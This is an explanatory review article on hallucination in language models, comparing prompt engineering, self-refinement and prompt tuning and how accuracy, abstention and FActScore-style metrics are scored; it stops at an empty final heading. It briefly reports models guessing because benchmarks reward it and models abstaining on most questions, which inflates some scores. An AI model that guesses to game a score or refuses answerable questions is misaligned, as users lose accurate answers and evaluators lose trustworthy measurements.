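# Self-refinement, prompt engineering and prompt tuning against hallucination in language models: what the evidence shows

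## Hallucination, the three remedies and how accuracy is scored

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, which change during training but not during ordinary use. This process does not check whether sentences are true, so a model can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. Researchers call this hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it as fluent, grammatical text that is inaccurate or unsupported by outside evidence, which can include documents given to the model.

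Developers can try to reduce hallucination by retraining the model, but this is expensive and most users cannot do it. Three cheaper remedies leave the model's weights unchanged. Prompt engineering improves the wording of the instructions, self-refinement has the model criticise and rewrite its own answer, and prompt tuning trains a short string of numbers that goes into the input alongside the words. Whether these remedies make the answers more accurate, or only make the model answer less often, depends on the task and, to a surprising degree, on how accuracy is scored.

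*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as text that conflicts with the model's training data or its input, and treats falsehood as a separate problem of factuality. Under this definition, a model that repeats an error from its training data does not hallucinate. Bang and colleagues separate the two problems because teaching a model to refuse when it is uncertain reduces hallucination in their sense but adds no knowledge, while supplying documents does add knowledge. Their definition is hard for outsiders to apply because developers seldom disclose what a model was trained on, and Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in. The broad definition is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether an answer is true.

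### Closed-book and grounded tasks

In a closed-book task, the model must answer from what it learned in training. A typical question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). It comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Such a test measures memory only when search is off. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues cleaned up the set and cut it to 1,000 questions, and they report near-perfect scores when models can use tools.

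In a grounded task, the model is given a text that contains the information it needs. One item in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a French hospital's study of pregnancies after the age of forty and asks it to summarise the outcomes for three kinds of complications, using only that passage. Errors are judged against the source text. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be right, but it still counts as a hallucination if the source text does not contain it.

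A good score on one kind of task is a poor predictor of the score on the other. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 got 57.1% on closed-book questions and 36.2% on grounded ones, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus got 30.6% and 62.1%. A remedy that works for summaries may therefore do nothing for trivia, and an average over both would not show this.

### What each method changes

Tonmoy, Zaman and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Hallucination Mitigation Techniques in Large Language Models*, sorted more than thirty-two techniques and grouped self-refinement, prompt tuning and document retrieval under prompt engineering. This category mixes different kinds of methods. Some of the self-refinement methods change a model's weights. Mind's Mirror, for example, trains a small model to imitate a larger one's evaluation of its own answers. LLM-Augmenter retrieves evidence,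 checks the draft against it and revises the prompt, so its gains can't be credited to revision alone. The studies in the survey are also dated, since they are from 2023 or earlier and concern models such as GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Alansari and Luqman use a newer division into methods based on prompts, retrieval, reasoning and training, and discuss iterative refinement with the reasoning methods. When judging the evidence, it is more useful to ask what each method changes, when it does so, and what access to the model it requires.

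Prompt engineering changes the text given to the model. The writer may add an instruction ("answer only if you are confident"), a few worked examples, or a request to reason step by step. This requires only a text box or access to a company's API, and the model produces the answer in a single call.

Self-refinement starts after the model has answered. In the usual loop, the model writes a draft, is prompted to find its errors, and is then prompted to rewrite the draft using that criticism. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the model reports no further errors. Text access is again enough, although each round adds model calls and therefore cost. The source of the criticism matters. Revision without search, tools, human comments or an answer key is called intrinsic self-correction. Some experiments end the loop as soon as the draft matches the known correct answer, called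 an oracle label. This also counts as outside help, since a real user has no such key. A fair baseline for comparison is self-consistency, which samples several answers to the same question and keeps the most common, because it also uses extra calls but involves no criticism.

Prompt tuning adds trained vectors to a language model's input. The model converts each fragment of a word into a vector, a list of numbers, and computes only with the vectors. An engineer can therefore place extra vectors, called the soft prompt, in front of those for the question, and they need not correspond to any word. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure of error reduction that also trains the model itself, adjusts only these extra vectors. If P is the soft prompt, x a question and y the desired answer, training adjusts P to minimise the sum of −log p(y | P, x) over all training examples, which makes the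 desired answers as probable as possible. A soft prompt of twenty vectors with 4,096 numbers each contains 81,920 trained numbers, about a hundred-thousandth of the number of weights in an eight-billion-weight model. Training happens once, before use, and the same vectors then accompany every question. The engineer must be able to compute gradients through the model and insert vectors where words normally go, which usually requires a model with downloadable weights. Training also requires a collection of questions with good answers.

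The other three methods have to be compared with retrieval, which changes what the model reads. A program sends the question to a search engine or database and adds the results to the input, which turns a closed-book question into a grounded one. Tonmoy and colleagues also describe systems that search as the model writes each sentence, and others that search afterwards to correct a finished draft. The common version requires only the ability to send the model text and read its output, but someone has to supply the documents and keep them current.

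### Correct, wrong or abstained

A test that marks answers only as right or wrong cannot distinguish a false answer from "I don't know". Wei and colleagues therefore use three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) illustrates them with the question of which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is an answer that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk probably scored too. Advice to look it up on the internet counts as not attempted.

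Some answers don't fit clearly into one grading category. Haas and colleagues had an automatic grader mark each of many answers ten times, with its randomness turned up, and then read by hand the answers whose grades varied most. These included correct answers with extra material, approximate figures (180 stars an hour where the answer key has 200), statements that the information does not exist, and answers that avoid the question without openly refusing. The revised grading rules give an acceptable range for numbers and count a list of guesses as an abstention unless the answer settles on one. Such rules matter when evaluating the remedies, because telling a model to be careful tends to produce these hard-to-grade answers.

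Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of abstentions. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, c/(c+i+a). Conditional accuracy is the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly, c/(c+i). The hallucination rate over all responses is i/(c+i+a). Wei and colleagues combine accuracy and conditional accuracy into one score by taking their harmonic mean, two divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The reciprocals add up to (c+i+a)/c + (c+i)/c = (2c+2i+a)/c, so the harmonic mean is 2c/(2c+2i+a).

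Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions under two prompts, A and B, and prompt B allows it to say "I don't know".

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (c) | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong (i) | 60 | 25 |
| Abstained (a) | 0 | 40 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 25% |
| Accuracy | 40% | 35% |
| Conditional accuracy | 40% | 58% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.40 | 0.44 |

A vendor could truthfully announce that prompt B cut hallucinations by more than half. A sceptic could just as truthfully reply that it made the model less accurate. The simplest story behind the numbers is that 35 wrong answers and 5 right ones turned into abstentions, in which case the model produced no correct answer that it had not produced before. (The totals alone do not prove this, since some answers may have changed from wrong to right while others went the opposite way. One has to compare question by question.)

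Which prompt is better depends on how serious an error is. Wei and colleagues propose an alternative score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −p for a wrong answer. Prompt A then scores 40 − 60p and prompt B scores 35 − 25p, so B scores higher when p exceeds one seventh. In a pub quiz, where wrong answers carry no penalty, p is zero and A is better. For questions about drug doses, any sensible p would probably favour B. The penalty also avoids a weakness of the harmonic mean, which can still reward guessing.

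Real models differ as sharply as the two prompts. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 34.4% of questions correctly and Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2%. But Claude abstained on almost two thirds of the set, and it was correct on 54.1% of the questions it attempted, compared with 35.5% for GPT-4o. These figures imply that GPT-4o answered about 63 questions in 100 incorrectly, and Claude about 16.

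"Hallucination rate" can mean the share of wrong answers among attempted questions or among all questions. Bang and colleagues use the first definition, which would give prompt B 42% instead of 25%. In their closed-book test, the small Llama-3.1-8B refused 83% of the questions and got 48% of the rest wrong, while the much larger Llama-3.1-405B refused 57% and got 27% of the rest wrong. Counted over all questions, the rates are about 8% for the small model and 12% for the large one. The small model looks safer by this measure, but it answered only 9% of the questions correctly, compared with 32% for the large one. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the refusal rate.

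A score that leaves out abstentions can mislead in the opposite direction. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) re-ran five methods that train a model's weights for factual accuracy. When they re-ran the released version of one method, KnowRL, the SimpleQA score rose from 2.00 to 5.71. The increase was mechanical, because the model abstained on most of the questions and the metric excluded refusals.

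### FActScore and other scores for long texts

A biography contains dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single true-or-false grade describes it poorly. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) breaks the text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and computes the share that a chosen reference supports. If a text y contains n(y) atomic facts and the reference supports s(y) of them, the text scores f(y) = s(y)/n(y). A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts to which it responded.

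In their main test, Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Paid annotators split each text into atomic facts, removed the irrelevant ones and checked the rest against the English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI 71.5%, even though PerplexityAI had a search engine and could have copied the right page. These systems are long out of date, but the measure is still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same two steps and the same assumptions. Both versions assume that whether the reference supports a fact is beyond dispute and that the reference does not contradict itself. They also give every fact equal weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death.

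FActScore measures only precision, as Min and colleagues point out. It doesn't count abstentions (ChatGPT declined 14% of the biographies) or omissions. One of their examples is a biography of Mary I of England that gets nearly every statement right but never explains how she got back into the line of succession. A prompt can therefore raise the score just by making the model write less. Later measures add a term for coverage. If S of a text's T claims are supported, precision is S/T and recall is the smaller of 1 and S/K, where K is a fixed number. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two. With K = 20, a short text with 9 of 10 claims supported has a precision of 0.90 but an F1@20 of only 0.60, while a longer text with 18 of 24 supported has a precision of 0.75 and an F1@20 of 0.82.

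Amatya and colleagues found another gap in the automatic versions of these measures, which credit any claim the evidence supports, whether or not it is relevant to the prompt. When they filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that answers at length. The evidence source, K and the grading model each affected the results more than any of the five training methods did. An improvement of two or three points in such a score is therefore weak evidence unless the rest of the evaluation stayed fixed.

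### How far model judges agree with people

Checking one biography by hand cost Min and colleagues about four dollars, so most studies use a model judge, a second language model that grades the answers. FActScore's automatic version does this too. Its advertised error of under 2% applies to a system's overall score, where mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, and not to judgments of single facts. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged single facts better than a weaker model but often gave a less accurate overall score, because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts and so did not cancel out.

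Judges do well on short answers with an answer key. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports 98% to 100% agreement with a human annotator who labelled 50 answers per model, refusals included, for each of three types of question. Bang and colleagues measured about 97% for recognising refusals and 96% for recognising wrong answers. With judges like these, calculations like the 100-question one are safe if the two prompts' scores differ by more than a few points.

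However, a model judge can be biased even when it has an answer key. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions with official answers, a model judge and human raters both graded GPT-4o's answers and agreed on 88.3% of them. The judge rejected another 10.8% that the raters accepted, often because a correct answer was not specific enough, and accepted only 0.9% that the raters rejected. GPT-4o's accuracy was 72% according to the raters and 62% according to the judge.

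Agreement drops when the judge must compare claims with documents. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested three judges on whether a source supports a claim. The judges matched one annotator on 90% to 95% of about a hundred claims and a second annotator on 80% to 90% of another hundred. The two annotators had agreed with each other on 88% of a shared sample, so part of the gap is ordinary human disagreement that a better judge would not remove. For claims taken from long closed-book answers, Bang and colleagues found 76.8% agreement.

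Whole documents are harder still to judge. Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges with human ratings of 320 long grounded answers, where a single unsupported claim makes the whole answer fail. The two judges they chose, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, agreed with the human ratings 76% and 72% of the time. A judge that passed every answer would have agreed about 79% of the time but caught no faulty answers, and Cheng and colleagues sensibly chose by a measure that gives good and faulty answers equal weight. Their percentages imply that Gemini caught 33 of the 68 faulty answers and wrongly failed 42 of the 252 good ones, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly failed 69. With errors of that size, a reported fall in hallucination on a summarising task could come from a change in style that makes the judge more likely to pass an answer.

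The problem persists with newer judges. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), an evaluation of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies, GPT-5.4 and human raters scored the same answers from 0 to 2. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.144 for correctness and 0.400 for whether the answer kept to the retrieved text. GPT-5.4 also gave higher correctness scores, averaging 1.44 against the human raters' 1.24. Because the legal judge was too strict and this one too lenient, no standard correction is available, and a study that relies on a model judge has to check the judge's scores by hand on a sample of the study's own answers.

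## Theory: what a prompt can change when the model's weights are fixed

A model can get a closed-book question wrong because its weights do not contain the fact, or because they contain it and the model still produces something else. A better prompt can fix the second kind of error. If the fact is missing, rewording the prompt can at most turn the wrong answer into an abstention, apart from lucky guesses and answers the model can infer from other facts. Stating the missing fact in the prompt would also work, but someone has to look it up first, which amounts to retrieval by hand. The benefit of rewording a prompt therefore depends on how many of the model's errors come from missing facts.

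### Missing facts and failed recall

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, separated the two errors in three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They asked each model questions from two trivia collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with three worked examples before each question. The model answered each question six times, once by choosing the most likely word at every step and five times with some randomness. It counted as knowing a fact if all six answers matched the key and as ignorant of it if none did; the questions in between (3% to 5%) were excluded. By this test, Llama knew 66% of the TriviaQA answers and 31% of the Natural Questions answers.

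Simhi and colleagues then asked the known questions again after a different, harmless instruction. Some instructions were to be accurate, some were written in the style of a hesitant user, and one described two students who only need to pass a test. The models now answered between 4% and 14% of the known questions wrongly. For instance, Llama had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate it answered "Arctic fox". The wording may not explain all of these errors, because the second round also used one worked example instead of three.

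To check this sorting, Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' internal activations as they answered, in the average direction from wrong answers to right ones. This adds no outside facts, so it should help mainly where the fact is already in the weights. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% on unknown ones.

Their counts suggest a rough upper limit on how many errors wording can fix in such small models. Under the instructions that demanded accuracy, Llama got about 840 known TriviaQA questions wrong, compared with about 7,360 questions that it had failed on all six attempts. Failed recall thus accounts for about a tenth of the errors on TriviaQA and about a twentieth on Natural Questions.

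A model that fails six times may still have encoded the fact, however, and the proportions are very different in larger models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and tested whether they could supply it. A fact counted as encoded if the model mostly got it right over eight attempts, either by continuing the text or by answering a question placed after it. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four questions without that text, two of them in the reverse direction ("Which band first played at the Boardwalk club?" instead of "Where did Oasis first play?"). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% directly. When the strongest models could reason before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had missed,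 but at most 20% of the missed facts they had not encoded.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since "encoded" requires one success and "known" requires four. Even so, the result suggests that prompting could help more than the *HACK* counts imply, at least when the prompt makes a model reason first.

Calderon and colleagues also found no significant average effect of rephrasing a question, in 104 statistical tests. *HACK* did find that new instructions caused errors, but Simhi and colleagues had selected questions that the model always answered correctly, so accuracy could only fall. Different instructions broke different answers, and any two groups of instructions shared only 29% to 47% of their combined errors. A new wording can thus change which questions a model gets wrong without changing how many.

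### Why rare facts produce errors

Some ignorance is unavoidable, even in a model that has read only true statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this by comparing writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Take an equal mixture of true statements and random plausible falsehoods, and use the model as a sorter: it accepts any statement to which it gives a probability above a certain threshold. If V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, then

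error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ.

For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the ratio |V|/|E| is small. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, here the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their frequency in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because when δ is large, just scaling some probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions. A well-trained model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore write false ones.

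How many such facts are there? Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has never read. Kalai and colleagues use an estimator due to Alan Turing: the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. Let sr be the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number N of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

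error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. If a fifth of the examples are birthdays that occur once, and δ is zero, the formula guarantees an error rate of about 18% for N = 100 million but only about 8% for N = 1 million. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as a floor of 20%, which is right for very large N.

Kalai and colleagues point out that the bound covers only base models, which have had only the initial training. This is their reply to the most common objection, that such theorems make hallucination sound inevitable. A program that had a table of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the same work, also points out that models can abstain, and adds that accuracy will never reach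 100% because some questions have no available answer. This answers the objection, but it also means that when the fact is missing, the way to avoid an error is to abstain.

A more technical complaint is that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines a fact as any statement that the source documents can contain. As *Innovation* (2026) observes, a model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version avoids this by defining E as the set of plausible falsehoods, but it assumes that the training text contains none. Real training text contains falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to raise the error rate further.

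In the results of Calderon and colleagues, rarity seems to hurt recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth, but it directly recalled only 63.3% and 84.6% of those encoded facts, respectively. A prompt may therefore be able to repair some errors about obscure subjects. These results do not refute the theorem, since a fact on a seldom-read page may still occur many times in the training data.

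### Guessing and the stated confidence target

Training after the initial stage could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score this way, and the tenth gives at most partial credit for abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a related article in *Nature* (2026), makes the same claim in its title.

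Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the prompt together with the scoring rule. The rule is the penalty score introduced earlier (1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention), with the penalty for a wrong answer set at t/(1−t) points. If the model's answer has a probability q of being correct, the expected score for answering is

q − (1−q) × t/(1−t).

This is positive when q(1−t) > (1−q)t. The term −qt appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves q > t. Answering therefore pays only if confidence exceeds the target. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but that belongs to a target of two thirds.)

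The rule agrees with the earlier example of 100 questions. The break-even penalty there, one seventh of a point, corresponds to a target of one eighth. On the simplest reading, that is also the share of the answers withdrawn by prompt B that had been correct.

A target written into a prompt helps only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right and uses that estimate to decide whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They leave open whether existing models adjust to a stated target, which would have to be tested in experiments that let models decline to answer. The *HACK* results suggest one obstacle. Models were highly certain in 9% to 43% of their errors on questions they had the knowledge to answer, depending on the model and the measure of certainty.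 A model that relied on that certainty would still give those wrong answers under any reasonable target.

It is harder to show that scoring causes models' overconfidence. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained the same small model twenty times on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarding only correct solutions. Across the runs, the model admitted between 26% and 90% of its failures, but the share of puzzles it solved varied only from 34% to 49%. Before this training, it had admitted 68% of its failures. Ten runs ended above that figure and ten below, so the reward did not consistently raise or lower admissions.

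This is only indirect evidence against Kalai and colleagues, because an admission in the puzzle comes after the attempt and loses no points, whereas an abstention gives up the chance of a correct answer. But the experiment does show that a behaviour can vary widely by accident when the reward does not depend on it. An instruction such as "say so if you are unsure" might therefore work well on one model and poorly on another from an almost identical training run.

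### When revision raises accuracy

Self-refinement gives the model a second attempt, and the second attempt can do harm as well as good. Let a be the accuracy of the first drafts, c the share of correct drafts that revision spoils, and w the share of wrong drafts that it repairs. A fraction a(1−c) of all answers start correct and stay correct, and a fraction (1−a)w start wrong and become correct. The new accuracy is

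a(1−c) + (1−a)w.

Suppose that revision spoils 10% of correct drafts and fixes 30% of wrong ones. A model with an initial accuracy of 0.50 rises to 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. A model that starts at 0.80 falls to 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78, because it has four correct drafts for every wrong one, and revision is only three times as likely to fix a wrong draft as to spoil a correct one.

Revision helps when (1−a)w is larger than ac, that is, when a is below w/(w+c). Here the break-even point is 0.75. If c and w stayed the same in every round, further rounds would move any starting accuracy closer to 0.75. The first model would rise from 0.60 to 0.66 and then to about 0.70, and the second would fall from 0.78 to about 0.77.

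The formula for a single round is only arithmetic, so it holds for whatever rates an experiment measures, including those from the controlled re-tests of self-correction. Forecasts over many rounds are less trustworthy because the two rates may not stay the same. The first round probably repairs the easy errors, so w should fall in later rounds, and a strong model's few errors may be hard ones from the start.

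The formula also shows why experiments with an oracle label can mislead. The label prevents revision from making a correct draft wrong, so c is zero and revision never lowers accuracy. With the label, the model that fell from 0.80 to 0.78 would rise to 0.86.

Abstentions need to be treated separately, because changing a draft to "I don't know" counts as spoiling a correct answer but not as repairing a wrong one. A critic prompt that mainly makes the model more cautious can therefore lower both accuracy and the hallucination rate, as prompt B did in the earlier example.

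The maximum w again depends on how often the model lacks the right answer. If the model holds the right answer to only a tenth of the questions it gets wrong, revision can hardly correct more than a tenth of them. With c = 0.1, revision would then lower the accuracy of any model that starts above 0.50.

Supporters of self-refinement often reply that checking an answer is easier than producing one. They are partly right, because a model can sometimes recognise an answer that it fails to produce. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, but in multiple-choice form the models generally did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones.

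But a multiple-choice question lists the right answer among its options, while a model revising its own draft has to produce it. If a birthday was never in the training data, the model has no more information when it critiques the draft than when it wrote it. Simhi and colleagues also tested several ways of catching errors that a model makes with high certainty despite having the correct knowledge. Two prompting methods, including one that tells the model to reflect on its answer, caught the smallest share. Classifiers that use the model's internal activations did best.

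### What words and soft prompts can express

Prompt tuning might escape some of these limits, because a vector can take far more values than a word. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) compares the two for a model that has a vocabulary of V tokens (words or parts of words), receives one token from the user and replies with one. There are V^V ways to assign a reply to every possible input. A one-token instruction can select at most V of them, but the paper constructs a model in which a single trained vector can select any of them. The vector lists the desired replies, with one number for each input. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the vector can select any of 27 assignments, while the instruction can select at most 3.

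Worded prompts have other limits. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that finding the best worded prompt for a given model and set of questions is NP-hard, so no known method finds it quickly in every case. They also proved that a prompt much shorter than the answer has little effect on the answer's average error per token, and that with a sufficiently long prompt the model tends to give the same answer to different questions if they have the same length and last token. These results concern worst cases and extreme lengths, so an engineer can still find a good prompt by trial and error. The length at which a prompt starts to override the question depends on the model.

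A theorem by Yu and colleagues bounds the difference between a prompt's success rate on N sample questions and its success rate on all such questions. For prompts of up to 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the formula requires about 430,000 questions to guarantee a difference of at most ten percentage points with 95% confidence. It requires so many because the guarantee covers every possible prompt of that length, including one picked because it happened to suit the sample. A few hundred questions are enough for a prompt fixed in advance. An engineer who tries many wordings on the same small test and reports the best score should therefore expect a lower score on new questions.

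Petrov and colleagues derive a structural limit on prefix-tuning, a stronger method than ordinary soft prompts because it inserts trained vectors at every layer of the network instead of only at the input. Any limit on prefix-tuning therefore applies to soft prompts too. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, reports a significant drop in performance when only the input vectors are trainable.

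The limit comes from attention, the step in which each position in the text takes a weighted average of information from other positions. The weights add up to 1. If a trained prefix receives a share α of the attention, every other weight shrinks by the same factor, 1−α. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three words become 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 when the prefix takes half. The first word still gets twice as much attention as the second. For a prefix with one vector s, the output of the step changes from t to

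αWs + (1−α)t,

where W is a fixed matrix of the model. The prefix mixes in a constant vector, Ws, whose direction does not depend on the question. Training the model's weights, by contrast, can change which words receive the most attention.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on very small models. They trained one to sort numbers in ascending order and then tried to make it sort in descending order. Retraining all the weights gave 85% accuracy and training a prefix gave 0%. A second model had learned four tasks but had no indication of which one to perform, so its accuracy on each was about 25%. A prefix raised this to 90–98%, depending on the task.

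In a larger version of the second model, a prefix could also combine two skills the model had already learned, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy. But it reached only 1% on a task that needed a new skill, replacing each number with its count in the list. LoRA, which makes small changes to the weights, reached 92% on that task with the same number of trained values, so the prefix did not fail merely because it had too few of them.

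Real language models have many layers, and Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that a prefix in one layer can change the attention in the next, although in a more restricted way than weight training can. In later work they showed that some models can approximate any function from one sequence to another, given the right prefix. They see no contradiction with the limits they found earlier, because such a model needs specially constructed weights and never has to change its attention. Still, the case against soft prompts is weaker than it first looked. One abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* calls them "strictly less expressive" than retraining the whole model, while the version published in 2024 has "potentially" instead of "strictly", and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits apply to large models.

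In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion from probability theory. They treat the trained model as a Bayesian predictor that starts with expectations from its training and updates them on the evidence in its input. A prompt is additional evidence that can direct the model towards a task its training covered, but for some other tasks no prompt is sufficient and the weights must change.

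None of these experiments with small models tested factual knowledge, but Petrov and colleagues infer from them that a prefix "cannot gain new knowledge" and can only bring out what the model already has. Taken literally, the claim that a prefix cannot gain knowledge is too strong. Their own construction stores a table of answers in a single vector, and a soft prompt with tens of thousands of trained numbers might memorise some of the answers it was trained on. Those answers would not help with other questions, just as knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help you work out the next person's. Researchers therefore have to test a trained soft prompt on facts that were not in its training examples.

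## Experiments by the inventors of self-refinement methods

The inventors of a revision procedure usually choose the tasks, the baseline and the score for its first test, and these choices can make the procedure look better than it is even when everyone is honest. Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published results of any of the five training methods they re-ran, so the original results for self-refinement call for some caution too. Most of these results also date from 2023 and concern older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 65B. They are still worth examining because later studies re-test the same procedures, and because readers can often tell from the detailed figures whether revision added correct facts or only removed wrong ones.

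### Self-Refine and its seven tasks

The best-known loop comes from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), in which one model drafts, criticises and rewrites. The rewriting prompt also contains the drafts and comments from earlier rounds. The prompts for all three steps include worked examples, which encourage the model to name a specific fault and a specific fix. If a program adds up the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, for instance, useful feedback is that the loop is slow and that n(n+1)/2 gives the same total. The procedure stops after four rounds, or earlier if the feedback contains a stopping signal, such as a high enough score.

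Madaan and colleagues tested self-refinement with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks: reversing the sentiment of a text, replying in a conversation, speeding up code, making code more readable, solving maths problems, inventing acronyms, and writing a sentence that contains 20 to 30 given keywords. They report an average gain of about 20 percentage points. None of the tasks tests recall of facts about the world.

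Maths comes closest to a test of hallucination, because each problem has one right answer, and self-refinement barely changed accuracy there. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. The gain exceeded five points only when an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, a form of oracle label. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed revisions of maths and code, and most of the failures came from the feedback rather than the rewriting. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed the wrong fix in 61%. The model mishandled good feedback in only 6%.

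The large gains came from tasks where people or GPT-4 chose the version they preferred. In the conversation task, GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6. These scores are the percentages of comparisons that the draft and the revision won against each other, so they add up to 100. The revision won about three times out of four, which is a good result, but this gain of 49.2 points is not comparable with a gain of 49.2 points in accuracy.

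The keyword task is more informative. Averaged over the three models, the score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round, 46.7 after two and 49.7 after three. The model can find the missing words by comparing its sentence with a list in the prompt, so it needs no other knowledge, whereas a closed-book question comes with no such list. Part of the gain may only make up for a weak first prompt, a possibility that a later re-run of the task examined.

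### Checking a draft with separate questions

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, designed their method from the start to reduce factual errors. The model writes a draft, plans questions to test its claims, answers them, and then rewrites the draft using the answers. In their example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The model generates questions about where each was born and answers Chicago, Queens and Boston. The final list keeps Trump and drops the other two.

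A model that can see its own draft tends to repeat it, errors included. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore compared four versions that differ in what the model sees while it answers the questions:

- In the joint version, one prompt produces both the questions and the answers, with the draft in view.
- In the two-step version, a separate prompt contains all the questions but not the draft.
- In the factored version, every question gets its own prompt, so the model sees neither the draft nor its other answers.
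- The factor-and-revise version adds a further prompt for each question, which compares the new answer with the draft and flags any conflict before the rewrite.

Hiding the draft clearly improved precision (the share of listed names that are correct) on questions that ask for lists. On the easier of two sets, precision was 0.29 for the joint version, 0.36 for the two-step version and 0.32 for the factored one. On the harder set, it was 0.15, 0.21 and 0.22. Separating the questions from each other, which takes many more calls, brought no consistent further gain on lists.

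All four versions of Chain-of-Verification ran on Llama 65B, which was not trained to follow instructions and so needed worked examples in every prompt. The Chain-of-Verification examples included verification questions and corrected answers, which the baseline's examples lacked. The baseline answered in a single pass, so these tests do not show whether self-consistency with the same number of model calls would have done as well as Chain-of-Verification.

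### Deleted errors and recovered facts

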